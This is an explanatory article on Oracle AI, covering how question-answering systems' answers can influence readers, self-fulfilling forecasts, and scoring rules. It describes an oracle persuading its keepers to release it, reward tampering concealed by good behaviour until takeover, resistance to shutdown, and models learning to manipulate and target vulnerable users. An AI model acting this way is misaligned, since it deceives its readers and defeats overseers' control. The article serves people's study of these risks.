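# Oracle AI and the influence of its answers on the people who read them

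## What an Oracle AI is, and why answering is a way of acting

An Oracle AI, or oracle for short, is an artificial intelligence system whose only action is to answer the questions people put to it. It cannot move a robot arm or spend money, for example. Researchers have discussed such systems since the 2000s as a possible way to benefit from a machine far more intelligent than its builders without letting it act freely in the world. The word has an older use in the theory of computation, where an oracle is an imaginary black box that gives the right answer to a certain kind of problem in a single step. People would have to build and train an Oracle AI, however, so its answers can be wrong or slanted.

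In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk, described an idea that newcomers kept reinventing, which was to build a superintelligence that only answers questions, so that nobody needs to worry about its goals. He thought this was mistaken because finding good answers already takes a powerful search directed at a goal. A commenter on the essay objected that an oracle has "rather obvious actuators: it produces advice". (An actuator is the part of a machine that moves things.) The name "oracle" probably comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, credits him with the name, while the EA Forum's reference entry *Oracle AI* says the proposal was "apparently" his.

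### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared oracles with two other kinds of system, genies and sovereigns. *Superintelligence 15*, a chapter summary from an online reading group that year, gives his definitions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. If the mayor of a city with low reservoirs asks an oracle how to avoid a shortage, it describes a plan for new pipes and water prices, which the city may adopt or ignore. A genie commanded to prevent the shortage lays the pipes and stops. A sovereign in charge of the city's welfare might have started laying pipes years earlier, before anyone noticed the problem.

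These categories are not sharply separate. Bostrom argued that each kind of system could more or less emulate the others, so all of them could ultimately bring about the same things. He also thought it less obvious than it seems which kinds are safer. An owner who asks an oracle for blueprints and builds whatever comes back gets most of what a genie offers, but more slowly. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a subtype of genie. An oracle is different in that nearly all the effects of its output come through a person, and the arguments both for and against its safety depend on that person.

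The literature on Oracle AI is mainly about systems that can take open-ended questions about the world, including questions about what people will do. A narrower oracle can be superintelligent and still not be a concern. Bostrom's example is the pocket calculator, which is better than any human at arithmetic.

### Why the idea appealed

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for oracles on the grounds that people with opposing values could agree on what makes one safe. If libertarians, communists, Kantians, nationalists and religious groups each tried to build an autonomous AI they considered safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the machines would differ as much as the groups do. But all the groups would agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers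 questions accurately, and Armstrong wrote that even the difference between Hitler and Gandhi does not matter on this point.

Armstrong then roughly estimated the size of this advantage using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a thing's shortest complete description. Human values need a much longer description than "stay put and answer accurately", so by this measure a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to specify than a safe oracle. He cautioned against taking the estimate too literally.

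The argument is stronger on staying put than on accuracy. It depends on each question having one accurate answer that is already settled when the oracle speaks. That holds for whether a theorem has a proof, but it may not hold for a forecast that the people concerned will read. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that when announcing a forecast affects the outcome, several different forecasts may each come true if announced. Armstrong's rival groups could therefore all insist on accuracy and still want different answers.

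Oracle AI also had a practical appeal. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes the hope that a superintelligent oracle, which can influence the world only through its user, might help researchers solve the design problems of more independent systems before anyone builds them. More recently, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI", which *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) presents as a prominent example of the oracle idea. One component generates theories to explain data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and the system as a whole is supposed to have no aims of its own.

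### The answer as an action

Even if confinement works perfectly, so that an oracle cannot tamper with its own hardware and nothing leaves the machine except its answers, one problem remains: "the AI can affect the world through its answers" (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*). There would be no point in building an oracle if nobody read its answers. Its readers (anyone who sees an answer and may act on it) might sell shares, evacuate a valley, or fund one laboratory and close another, depending on which answer they get. The state of the world next month therefore depends partly on what the oracle said, and a system that selects one answer out of many is also selecting, knowingly or not, among the futures that follow from them.

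*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to current technology. A language model that answers questions in a world that persists from one question to the next is an agent whose actions are text. It has less control than a robot and fewer ways to act, but both are agents.

An oracle's answers can influence what people do without making the oracle dangerous. A thermometer also influences people, who read it and put on a coat, and nobody calls it an agent. An oracle's influence is dangerous only if the system can tell, at least roughly, how readers will respond to different answers, and something in its design or training favours answers that get certain responses. Although a thermometer meets neither condition, a system may meet both if it can predict human behaviour and its makers score it by what happens after it answers.

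### From escape to the content of answers

Early writers on Oracle AI worried mostly that it would escape its confinement. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the first long treatment of the subject in a peer-reviewed journal, defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, so it counts answering as a way of acting. The paper covers physical security, but also social engineering (getting people to do what one wants by exploiting their trust or weaknesses) and which questions are safe to ask. It concludes that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous.

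Armstrong's 2013 paper lists things that a confined oracle could do with words alone. Some involve leaving the box. The oracle could offer its keeper a world without poverty or disease in return for its freedom, or find the argument that works on that particular keeper. Yudkowsky had role-played such conversations with volunteers. Other items on the list don't require escape. An oracle could supply brilliant technical designs with hidden flaws, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare switch it off. Armstrong also considered limiting the output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". He thought this would slow an attack through persuasion, but the oracle could still push human development in one direction or another through the content of its answers. He saw a possible remedy in what he calls utility indifference, a change to a system's goals that makes it indifferent to a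 chosen event. Such a change might make an oracle indifferent to what its answers do to people.

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed perfect confinement and modelled the remaining problem as a very small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects reward on the way. The oracle begins just after a human has asked a question. It can give one of the outputs o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, which ends the process, or it can give the output e. The output e is also a message, but reading it eventually leads people to release the oracle. Release carries the highest reward available, so any competent reward-maximiser in this position outputs e.

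That conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, so the model is no evidence that a real oracle could persuade people to release it, as Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge. Nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people, so they assume the worst, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. The model is useful because the same reasoning applies to any other reaction that earns the oracle more reward than an honest answer would, such as readers behaving in a way that makes a forecast come true. Both designs proposed in the paper target this link between readers' reactions and reward. The counterfactual oracle earns reward only on answers that nobody reads, and the low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers fixed in advance.

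### Four things an answer can do

Some kinds of influence are the whole reason for having an oracle, and an invented example helps to separate them from the others. A city treasurer keeps public money in a local bank and asks an oracle how likely the bank is to fail within the month. The oracle answers 70 per cent.

The answer may simply inform the treasurer, who learns something true about the bank's position and moves the city's deposit in an orderly way. In that case, the bank survives or fails as it would have anyway.

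An oracle's prediction may change the event it predicts. Suppose an oracle estimates the chance that a bank will fail, and someone leaks the figure. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails as a result. This could happen even if the oracle gave only a number, in good faith, and had no model of depositors at all. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* notes that advice can alter the outcome it is meant to inform, and that even an AI without situational awareness, meaning a grasp of its own position in the world, can produce a self-fulfilling prophecy.

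It may persuade the treasurer through the page of explanation that accompanies the figure. Its choice and wording of reasons may lead the treasurer to believe or do something that the figure alone would not support, such as trusting the oracle with the city's whole portfolio or no longer asking the bank's auditors for a second opinion. This can change the treasurer without changing what happens to the bank. When such influence serves the system's own objective, in ways that readers do not see or would not accept, it is manipulation.

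Or the answer may be true and useful, but the oracle's owner may use it to do harm. The treasurer tells no one, bets against the bank's shares and profits while other depositors lose their savings. The oracle has worked as intended, and Bostrom lists this kind of misuse as a separate danger. It is a serious one, but even a perfectly honest oracle would not prevent it, and the remedies concern who owns an oracle and who may question it.

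Research on oracles and their readers mainly concerns answers that change the event they predict and answers that persuade, because in both cases a system could gain by choosing answers for their effect. An answer can do both, as when a frightening explanation makes a run on the bank more likely than the predicted figure alone would have. Neither kind of influence is limited to hypothetical superintelligences. Armstrong and O'Rourke count news aggregators that feed people stories that agree with their existing views as very weak manipulative oracles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content every day and that this content can shape their opinions, purchases and actions. It considers much of this influence benign or even beneficial, and reserves the word "manipulation" for changing people's beliefs or behaviour without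 their full awareness or consent.

### Reward, episodes and scoring a forecast

Whether an oracle could gain from the effects of its answers depends on how its makers score it. A reward is a number that measures how well the system did, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that earns more reward. An episode is the period from the question to the final reward; nothing that happens afterwards affects the oracle's score. If the treasurer's oracle receives its reward at the end of the month, when everyone knows whether the bank has failed, the episode includes the whole month and everything depositors do during it.

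The natural way to reward a forecaster is with a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a rule S(F, o), which scores an answer o against a measurable quantity F, as proper if its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The forecaster then does best by reporting its true estimate. For an event that either happens or does not, the best-known example is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), where lower is better.

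Suppose the oracle's true estimate is that the bank fails with probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its loss is 0.3² = 0.09 should the bank fail and 0.7² = 0.49 should the bank survive. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Caution costs the same: a report of 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, when the true probability is p and the report is q, the expected loss is

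(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when q = p. The second is a floor that comes from the uncertainty of the event. When p = 0.7, the floor is 0.21, and no honest forecaster can average below it.

This follows a general recipe. Take any strictly convex function g (a curve that bends upwards everywhere) and let the score be g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). The expected score is then the height at E(F) of the tangent to the curve at o. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the forecaster maximises the expected score by choosing o = E(F). With g(o) = o², the recipe gives the squared-error score, apart from a term F². Armstrong and O'Rourke say that this term does no harm, because the oracle has no influence over it.

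The remark is correct for their design, since nobody reads the answers that count for reward. It can fail for an ordinary oracle, because F is whatever happens in the world, and readers who have seen o help to make it happen. The floor p(1 − p) is then no longer fixed either. For example, an answer that leads depositors to queue at a bank could raise its chance of failing from 70 to 95 per cent, which would lower the floor from 0.21 to 0.0475 and make the outcome much easier to forecast.

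## Why an oracle might want to influence its readers

A run on the bank would improve the score of the treasurer's oracle, but the oracle would not necessarily try to start one. An oracle "wants" to influence its readers, in the sense used here, if its design or training makes it select answers for their effects on people, whether or not it has feelings.

Whether an oracle wants to influence its readers depends more on its training than on anything that happens afterwards. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call a system's reward "a kind of fiction", because a finished system often runs with fixed parameters and receives no reward. But it still behaves as if it were maximising the reward it had during training, so that reward helps to predict what it will do.

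### Where a motive could come from

An oracle could have a goal about the outside world. Suppose an investment firm trains a system to raise the value of its portfolio, then decides that letting it trade is too risky and only allows it to answer questions. Training has already shaped how the system makes choices. When an analyst asks which companies are likely to fail, the answer that best serves the portfolio may be a list that scares other investors into selling certain shares. A firm could also produce such a goal by accident. Training rewards behaviour, so an oracle that answers accurately to gain trust for some later purpose earns the same reward as one that just answers accurately.

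An oracle can usually pursue its goal better if people keep it running, whatever that goal is. Researchers call it instrumental convergence when very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, uses this idea to explain why AI agents have resisted deactivation in experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, all in adversarial settings. An oracle stays in service only while its owners trust it and find it useful, so almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to care what they think of it.

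Reward itself can become a goal of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent serious about maximising reward would rationally turn to reward tampering, which means taking control of the mechanism that issues the reward. An honest oracle earns reward only when it answers a question well, but an oracle that controlled the mechanism could give itself the maximum reward at every moment. People would shut it down if they noticed the tampering, so it would have to behave well until it had a workable plan for taking over. If this is right, a long record of good answers is weak evidence of what the oracle would do given the chance. But the argument depends on the oracle caring about reward far into the future. An oracle that cares only about the current episode would gain no more from permanent control of the mechanism than from one perfect score.

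Even an oracle rewarded for accuracy, which is what its owners want, can become more accurate without getting better at forecasting. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, mentions two ways: changing the world so that it is simpler to predict, and manipulating users into asking easy questions. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25 on an event with a 50 per cent chance, compared with 0.0099 on an event with a 99 per cent chance. An oracle scored on its average loss over a year would therefore gain if it gave dull, confusing answers to hard questions and delightful answers to easy ones, until people stopped asking the hard ones. This only works if the score covers more than one question. An oracle that gains nothing from later questions could still benefit from making the outcome of the current one more predictable.

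An oracle rewarded for its reader's approval can earn more reward by changing the reader, without changing any outcome. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system trained on human feedback could do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Flattery is a milder form of this. An accuracy score eventually depends on what happened, but an approval score depends on what the reader believes when she gives her rating. An investor may rate an answer highly because it calls her plan sound, and the rating stands even if she loses money on the plan a year later.

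A language model might also learn to influence people without being rewarded for it. Developers first train these models to predict text that people wrote, and people write to sell things, win arguments and get what they want. A model that predicts such text well must be able to write persuasively, and it may do so whenever a conversation resembles one in which a human writer would have tried to persuade. It might also write like a character who is afraid of being switched off, since many such characters appear in fiction. Making the reward independent of readers' reactions would not remove a habit learned from predicting text.

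This last possibility is difficult to test. When a model resists shutdown in an experiment, it may be imitating human fear, or it may have worked out that it cannot finish its task once it is off. Chin favours the second explanation, and attributes the resistance to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct. An oracle has no tools apart from its answers, so results from agents that can run programs or copy files may not apply to it.

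### The worst case

Armstrong and O'Rourke's release model gives release the highest reward, whichever of these motives an oracle has. A goal about the outside world or the prospect of reward tampering would justify that ranking. It is harder to see why an oracle that cares only about one accurate forecast would value release so highly.

The model also assumes that e, the output that leads to release, is certain to work, but the oracle would not need certainty. Suppose an honest answer earns 1, release earns 1,000 and a failed attempt earns nothing. The oracle then does better on average by trying e if e has more than a one in a thousand chance of working.

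Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst partly because they are uncertain how powerful AI will become and what precautions people would take. They also mention role-played conversations in which the person playing the oracle persuaded the other person to release it surprisingly often. This is some evidence that people can be talked into releasing an oracle they meant to keep confined, but the role-plays involved no AI and released nothing dangerous.

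A design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in easier ones, but it might fail in the model and still work well with a real system. The model also cannot show that any training method would produce an oracle that values release above everything else. Nor is the model a worst case in every respect. The counterfactual oracle, for example, is safe only if nobody and nothing can manipulate the automatic system that scores its hidden answers.

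### From the answer, through the world, to the reward

A less extreme way to look for a motive is to trace how an answer could affect the score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) does this with a graph whose arrows show what causally affects what. The graph also marks what the agent chooses and which quantity it tries to maximise.

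Their diagram of a question-answering system has four parts: the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. An arrow runs from the question to the answer, because the system sees the question before it answers. Another runs from the answer to the world, because people read the answer and act on it. The reward depends on whether the answer turned out to be correct, so arrows run into it from the other three parts. The oracle can therefore raise its reward by choosing an answer that matches the world, as its makers intended, or by choosing one that leads people to make it come true.

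The paper defines an incentive mathematically. Let V be the expected reward, π the agent's rule for choosing answers, and c a way of controlling some variable X, such as the state of the world. The agent has an incentive to influence X if

max V(π, c) > max V(π),

where the left side is the best it could expect if it could also control X, and the right side is the best it could expect without that control. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from X to the reward, once they have removed the arrows that carry information the agent has no use for. In the oracle's diagram an arrow leads from the world to the reward, so the oracle can have an incentive to influence the world.

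Having an incentive in this sense is different from being able to act on it. An oracle whose makers score its forecast against tomorrow's rainfall would do better if it could control the weather, so it has the incentive. But people who read the forecast and pick up umbrellas do not change the rain. Conversely, an oracle that gets no reward for its published answers could start a bank run but would gain nothing by it. The dangerous case is when the answer affects the world in a way that changes the reward. For example, an oracle forecasts a share price, traders act on the forecast, and the makers score it against the price a week later. A designer can prevent this by removing either the answer's effect on the world or the world's effect on the reward, and the counterfactual oracle always lacks one of the two.

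In much ordinary machine learning, a system cannot earn reward by influencing its readers. In supervised learning, it trains on examples that come with the correct answers, and nothing it says can change those answers. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that even after release, when its answers may affect the world, such a system keeps answering as if they had no effect. But the system can gain from influencing readers if developers keep training it on outcomes that follow from its own published answers. In their example, a trusted system forecasts that a company's shares will soon be worthless, and the forecast may bankrupt the company and so earn the system full reward.

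When a diagram permits an incentive, the theorem guarantees only that the incentive exists for some set of probabilities. For others it may be tiny or absent, for instance if hardly anyone believes the oracle. The diagrams also describe an agent that already knows how its answers lead to reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether a learning system would discover this.

### When training finds a hidden incentive

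Krueger and colleagues ran some of the first experiments on this question. They say an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. They call the incentive revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. A system may still not pursue a revealed incentive, either because it is too weak to exploit it or by chance.

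*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* studies the shift that occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by learning what its readers like or by changing its readership until the clicks are easy to predict.

Two very small tests examine when a learner would take the unintended route. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and is penalised for squared error. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other is exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all the variance of the other number next time. A learner that takes the next round into account can therefore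 lower its total expected error this way if that variance is greater than 0.25.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are as follows.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. Steady cooperation earns 0 a round and steady defection earns −½, so an agent that takes future reward into account should cooperate. Krueger and colleagues set their agents to ignore all future reward. These agents should defect, so if they mostly cooperated, the hidden incentive was affecting their behavior.

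Plain learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, making small random changes to the copies' settings. Learners in large populations now often failed, and failure became more common as populations grew and replacement became more frequent. Each learner was still short-sighted, and nobody had changed the loss or the reward. But a learner that happened to sacrifice present reward for future reward tended to be ahead when the learners were compared, so the selection step copied it.

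A learner can also fail without a selection step. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, which pay 0, and most of its experience of defecting came from rounds that pay −½. It could therefore estimate cooperating to be about as good as defecting, even though it considered only the current round. One common safety proposal is to make oracles optimise only for the current episode, but this result suggests that setting a learner to ignore the future does not always make it behave that way.

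The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners among parallel copies of the environment so that none of them stays to benefit from its own sacrifice. This reduced the failures in both tests almost to the level of the plain algorithms, but cooperation still reached as much as 20 per cent with only ten learners and replacement after every step.

They then simulated a news recommender. Seeing a topic at the top of the page made users more interested in it, and users who disliked what they saw there came back less often. Each run used a population of 20 recommenders. In 20 runs, population-based training replaced the weakest recommenders every ten steps, and another 20 runs did not use it. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one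 type of user was left. Among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those trained this way had shifted their audience more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below that level they had shifted it less, so only fairly good predictors seemed to exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

These were tiny systems, and the researchers built the recommender's world so that its audience would shift in any case. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often real products change their users to get a better score. But they show that two learning methods can produce different behaviour from the same score, so inspecting the score is not enough to predict behaviour. Selection can also happen outside what the developers call training. A company might train several versions of a short-sighted oracle and keep the one with the best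 forecasting record over the past year. That choice could favour a version whose answers had made the year easier to predict.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these tests on large language models. The closest later work is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams and Carroll (2024). They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train language models on feedback from simulated users in realistic settings. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Someone who checked a hundred random conversations would see, on average, only two with vulnerable users, and could easily conclude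 that the model was fine.

In that experiment, the reward came directly from users' reactions, so the incentive to manipulate them was obvious. The result is good evidence that language models can learn to manipulate people when rewarded for it, at least when the people are simulated. The experiment did not test whether a model rewarded for accurate forecasts would learn to make its forecasts come true.

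### Does a pure predictor have any motive?

The arguments so far assume that an oracle maximises a quantity. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned this in an essay about the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route or ask for another. Google Maps does not maximise any overall quantity that depends on the driver accepting its suggestion, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

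Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate manipulation. He thought writers on Oracle AI had overlooked this possibility and imagined either a dangerous agent trapped in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to be helpful, whereas a tool has no wishes. He also expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could work as one.

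Yudkowsky replied the same year, objecting mainly to the apparently harmless step of explaining the result to the user. A chess program may choose a move after examining millions of positions, more than anyone could read, so something has to decide which few to show. The choice would be far larger for a plan for a whole economy. If the program selects the explanation that will give the user the most accurate beliefs, it has to predict how the user will respond to different explanations and pick one for its effect. If it selects the explanation that the user will find clearest or most satisfying, it is again choosing words for their effect on the reader. An instruction to "just make suggestions" does not specify which rule the program follows.

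The disagreement depends partly on whether the calculation and the explanation are separate. Karnofsky's claim was about systems in which programmers can separate the two, and he said he was not highly confident that intelligence always divides this way. Google Maps fits his description because people wrote the scoring and the display as separate code. In a language model, the same trained network works out an answer and words it, and a reward for the finished text shapes both. Karnofsky was right that a powerful search does not by itself create a wish to influence anyone. But if training has favoured explanations that get a certain response from readers, the system will still influence them even if it is called a tool.

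*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the researcher Abram Demski, returns to the dispute with a machine whose only job is to predict. Such a machine could end up making self-fulfilling predictions without ever searching for them. Suppose its makers retrain it every month on what happened, including how people reacted to the previous month's predictions. Training corrects predictions that turned out wrong and leaves alone the ones that came true, including those that came true because people read them. Over time, the machine may settle on predictions of that kind. A better machine might predict this result and start making such predictions right away.

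Two days after the story appeared, John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered the prize for an explanation of how a predictor could go wrong if it does not think of itself as part of the world it predicts. Some commenters thought that keeping the machine unaware of itself might help. In his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell argues that this would not be enough. The treasurer's oracle might not know it is the oracle, but notice that the city has a mysterious forecaster whose predictions always seem to come true. It would first expect the bank to struggle, then reason that the forecaster will announce this, work out how depositors will react, and revise its prediction to match. It would repeat these steps until the prediction stopped changing, and give the result as its answer. Maxwell blames the combination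 of a belief in very reliable predictors and a method that keeps revising a prediction until it seems plausible.

This oracle gains nothing from the bank's failure, so Karnofsky could fairly say it has no motive. Its answer may still cause the failure. If "the bank will survive" and "the bank will fail" would each come true once published, an oracle without a motive gives whichever answer its reasoning happens to reach, but an oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to choose the answer more certain to come true.

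## Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast can help cause the event it predicts, help prevent it, or make no difference, depending on how readers react. A reaction function R describes this effect by giving, for each forecast p that an oracle might publish, the probability R(p) of the event once people have read p. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, the arrow from the answer to the world shows only that readers can react, while R specifies how much.

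If nobody can affect the event, as with tomorrow's rain, R(p) is the same for every p. If readers help to bring about what they expect, R(p) rises with p. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers who hear that a route is clear switch to it and fill it up.

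A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still correct after readers have reacted to it. If R(p) is the probability of the event after readers react to the forecast, this means that R(p) = p, and p is a fixed point of R. Suppose an oracle forecasts a 0.7 probability that a bank will fail, and the forecast starts a run that raises the probability to 0.95. The forecast is not self-consistent, and an honest oracle would have had to give a different number.

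### Can a public forecast be correct?

Social scientists were arguing about whether such a number exists long before anyone proposed an Oracle AI. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, he thought that any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, which would necessarily invalidate the forecast. He believed this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* groups Morgenstern in this debate with the philosopher Karl Popper, who called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, Oedipus's parents abandon him because of a prophecy, and so set off the events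 that fulfil it.

Two papers published in 1954 showed that a public prediction can be correct even when people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the likely winner (a bandwagon effect) or the likely loser (an underdog effect). All three argued that a correct public prediction exists as long as the reaction function, which relates the outcome to the published prediction, is continuous (its graph has no jumps).

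For a single probability, the proof can be drawn as a graph in a square. The forecast p runs along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the resulting probability R(p) runs up the side, also from 0 to 1. On the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, the forecast equals the result. The graph of R starts on or above this diagonal, because R(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because R(1) cannot be more than 1. If the graph has no jumps, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent. This is the intermediate value theorem applied to R(p) − p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for more than two outcomes.

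The argument holds even when readers' reactions tend to push the outcome away from the forecast. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 0.9 − 0.8p once drivers have heard a forecast of p. A forecast of 0.9 lowers the chance to 0.18, and a forecast of 0.1 raises it to 0.82. But a forecast of 0.5 is correct, because the chance is then 0.5. Morgenstern was right that a forecaster who ignores the reaction will usually be wrong, but mistaken that the reaction makes a correct forecast impossible, at least for a forecaster who knows R.

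*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some authors find continuous reaction functions socially unrealistic and conclude that the 1954 result, which assumes continuity, rarely applies. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold, which can make the reaction discontinuous. Suppose a student has a 0.7 probability of finishing school with help and 0.5 without it, and counsellors help everyone with a forecast below 0.6. Any forecast below 0.6 then leads to a probability of 0.7, and any other forecast leads to 0.5, so no forecast can be correct.

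This objection matters most when one reader or one rule decides what happens. If thousands of depositors each had their own threshold for withdrawing their money, the reaction function would be steep in places but close to continuous. Even where the 1954 proof applies, it does not show how to find a self-consistent forecast, how many there are, or whether a forecaster would want to report one.

Most research on scoring rules, which are used to reward forecasters, assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy made this assumption explicitly.

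### When the best-scoring forecast is false

An invented example shows what can happen without that assumption. A firm fails with probability 0.3 if nobody publishes a forecast. If an oracle publishes the forecast p, suppliers and lenders become nervous and the firm fails with probability

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

Without a forecast, the probability of failure is 0.3. Publishing a forecast of p changes that probability to 0.3 + 0.5p, so a forecast of 0.3 would raise it to 0.45. The only forecast the oracle can honestly publish is the self-consistent one, 0.6, which solves p = 0.3 + 0.5p.

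Now suppose the oracle's makers score it by Brier loss against what happens to the firm. The oracle's expected loss is

R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The loss falls steadily as p rises, so the oracle minimizes it by reporting 1.0. The table splits the loss into the penalty for misreporting, (p − R(p))², and the floor, R(p)(1 − R(p)).

| Forecast | True probability of failure | Penalty for misreporting | Floor | Expected loss |
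|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The report of 1.0 is false, because the firm still has a one in five chance of surviving. The exaggeration lowers the oracle's score by 0.04, but the firm's fate is now easier to predict, which raises the score by 0.08. The false report also makes failure 20 percentage points more likely than an honest forecast would, and 50 points more likely than no forecast would. Publishing the honest forecast also does harm, because it doubles the risk of failure from 0.3 to 0.6. A self-consistent forecast is accurate, but the people it concerns might still be better off if nobody had published it.

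The result depends on how strongly readers react. If R(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.375, while the forecast with the lowest expected loss is one third. In this case the oracle slightly understates the danger, which leaves the firm a little safer than an honest forecast would. The Brier loss rewards certainty in either direction and does not account for the firm's welfare.

Setting the derivative of the expected Brier loss to zero gives a condition that any best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 must meet:

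p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½).

The left side is the error in the report. The right side is the slope of the reaction function at the reported value, multiplied by the report's distance from one half. The error is therefore zero only if the reaction function is flat there or the report is exactly one half. If readers tend to fulfil forecasts, the slope is positive and the report is overconfident, meaning it is further from one half than the truth is. If they tend to defeat forecasts, the slope is negative and the report is underconfident.

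### No proper scoring rule solves this in general

No strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that a self-consistent forecast will score best. Such rules make an honest report the only best one as long as forecasts do not affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any such rule, and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, there is a reaction function for which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but a different report scores better. The reaction is mild, since a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the outcome.

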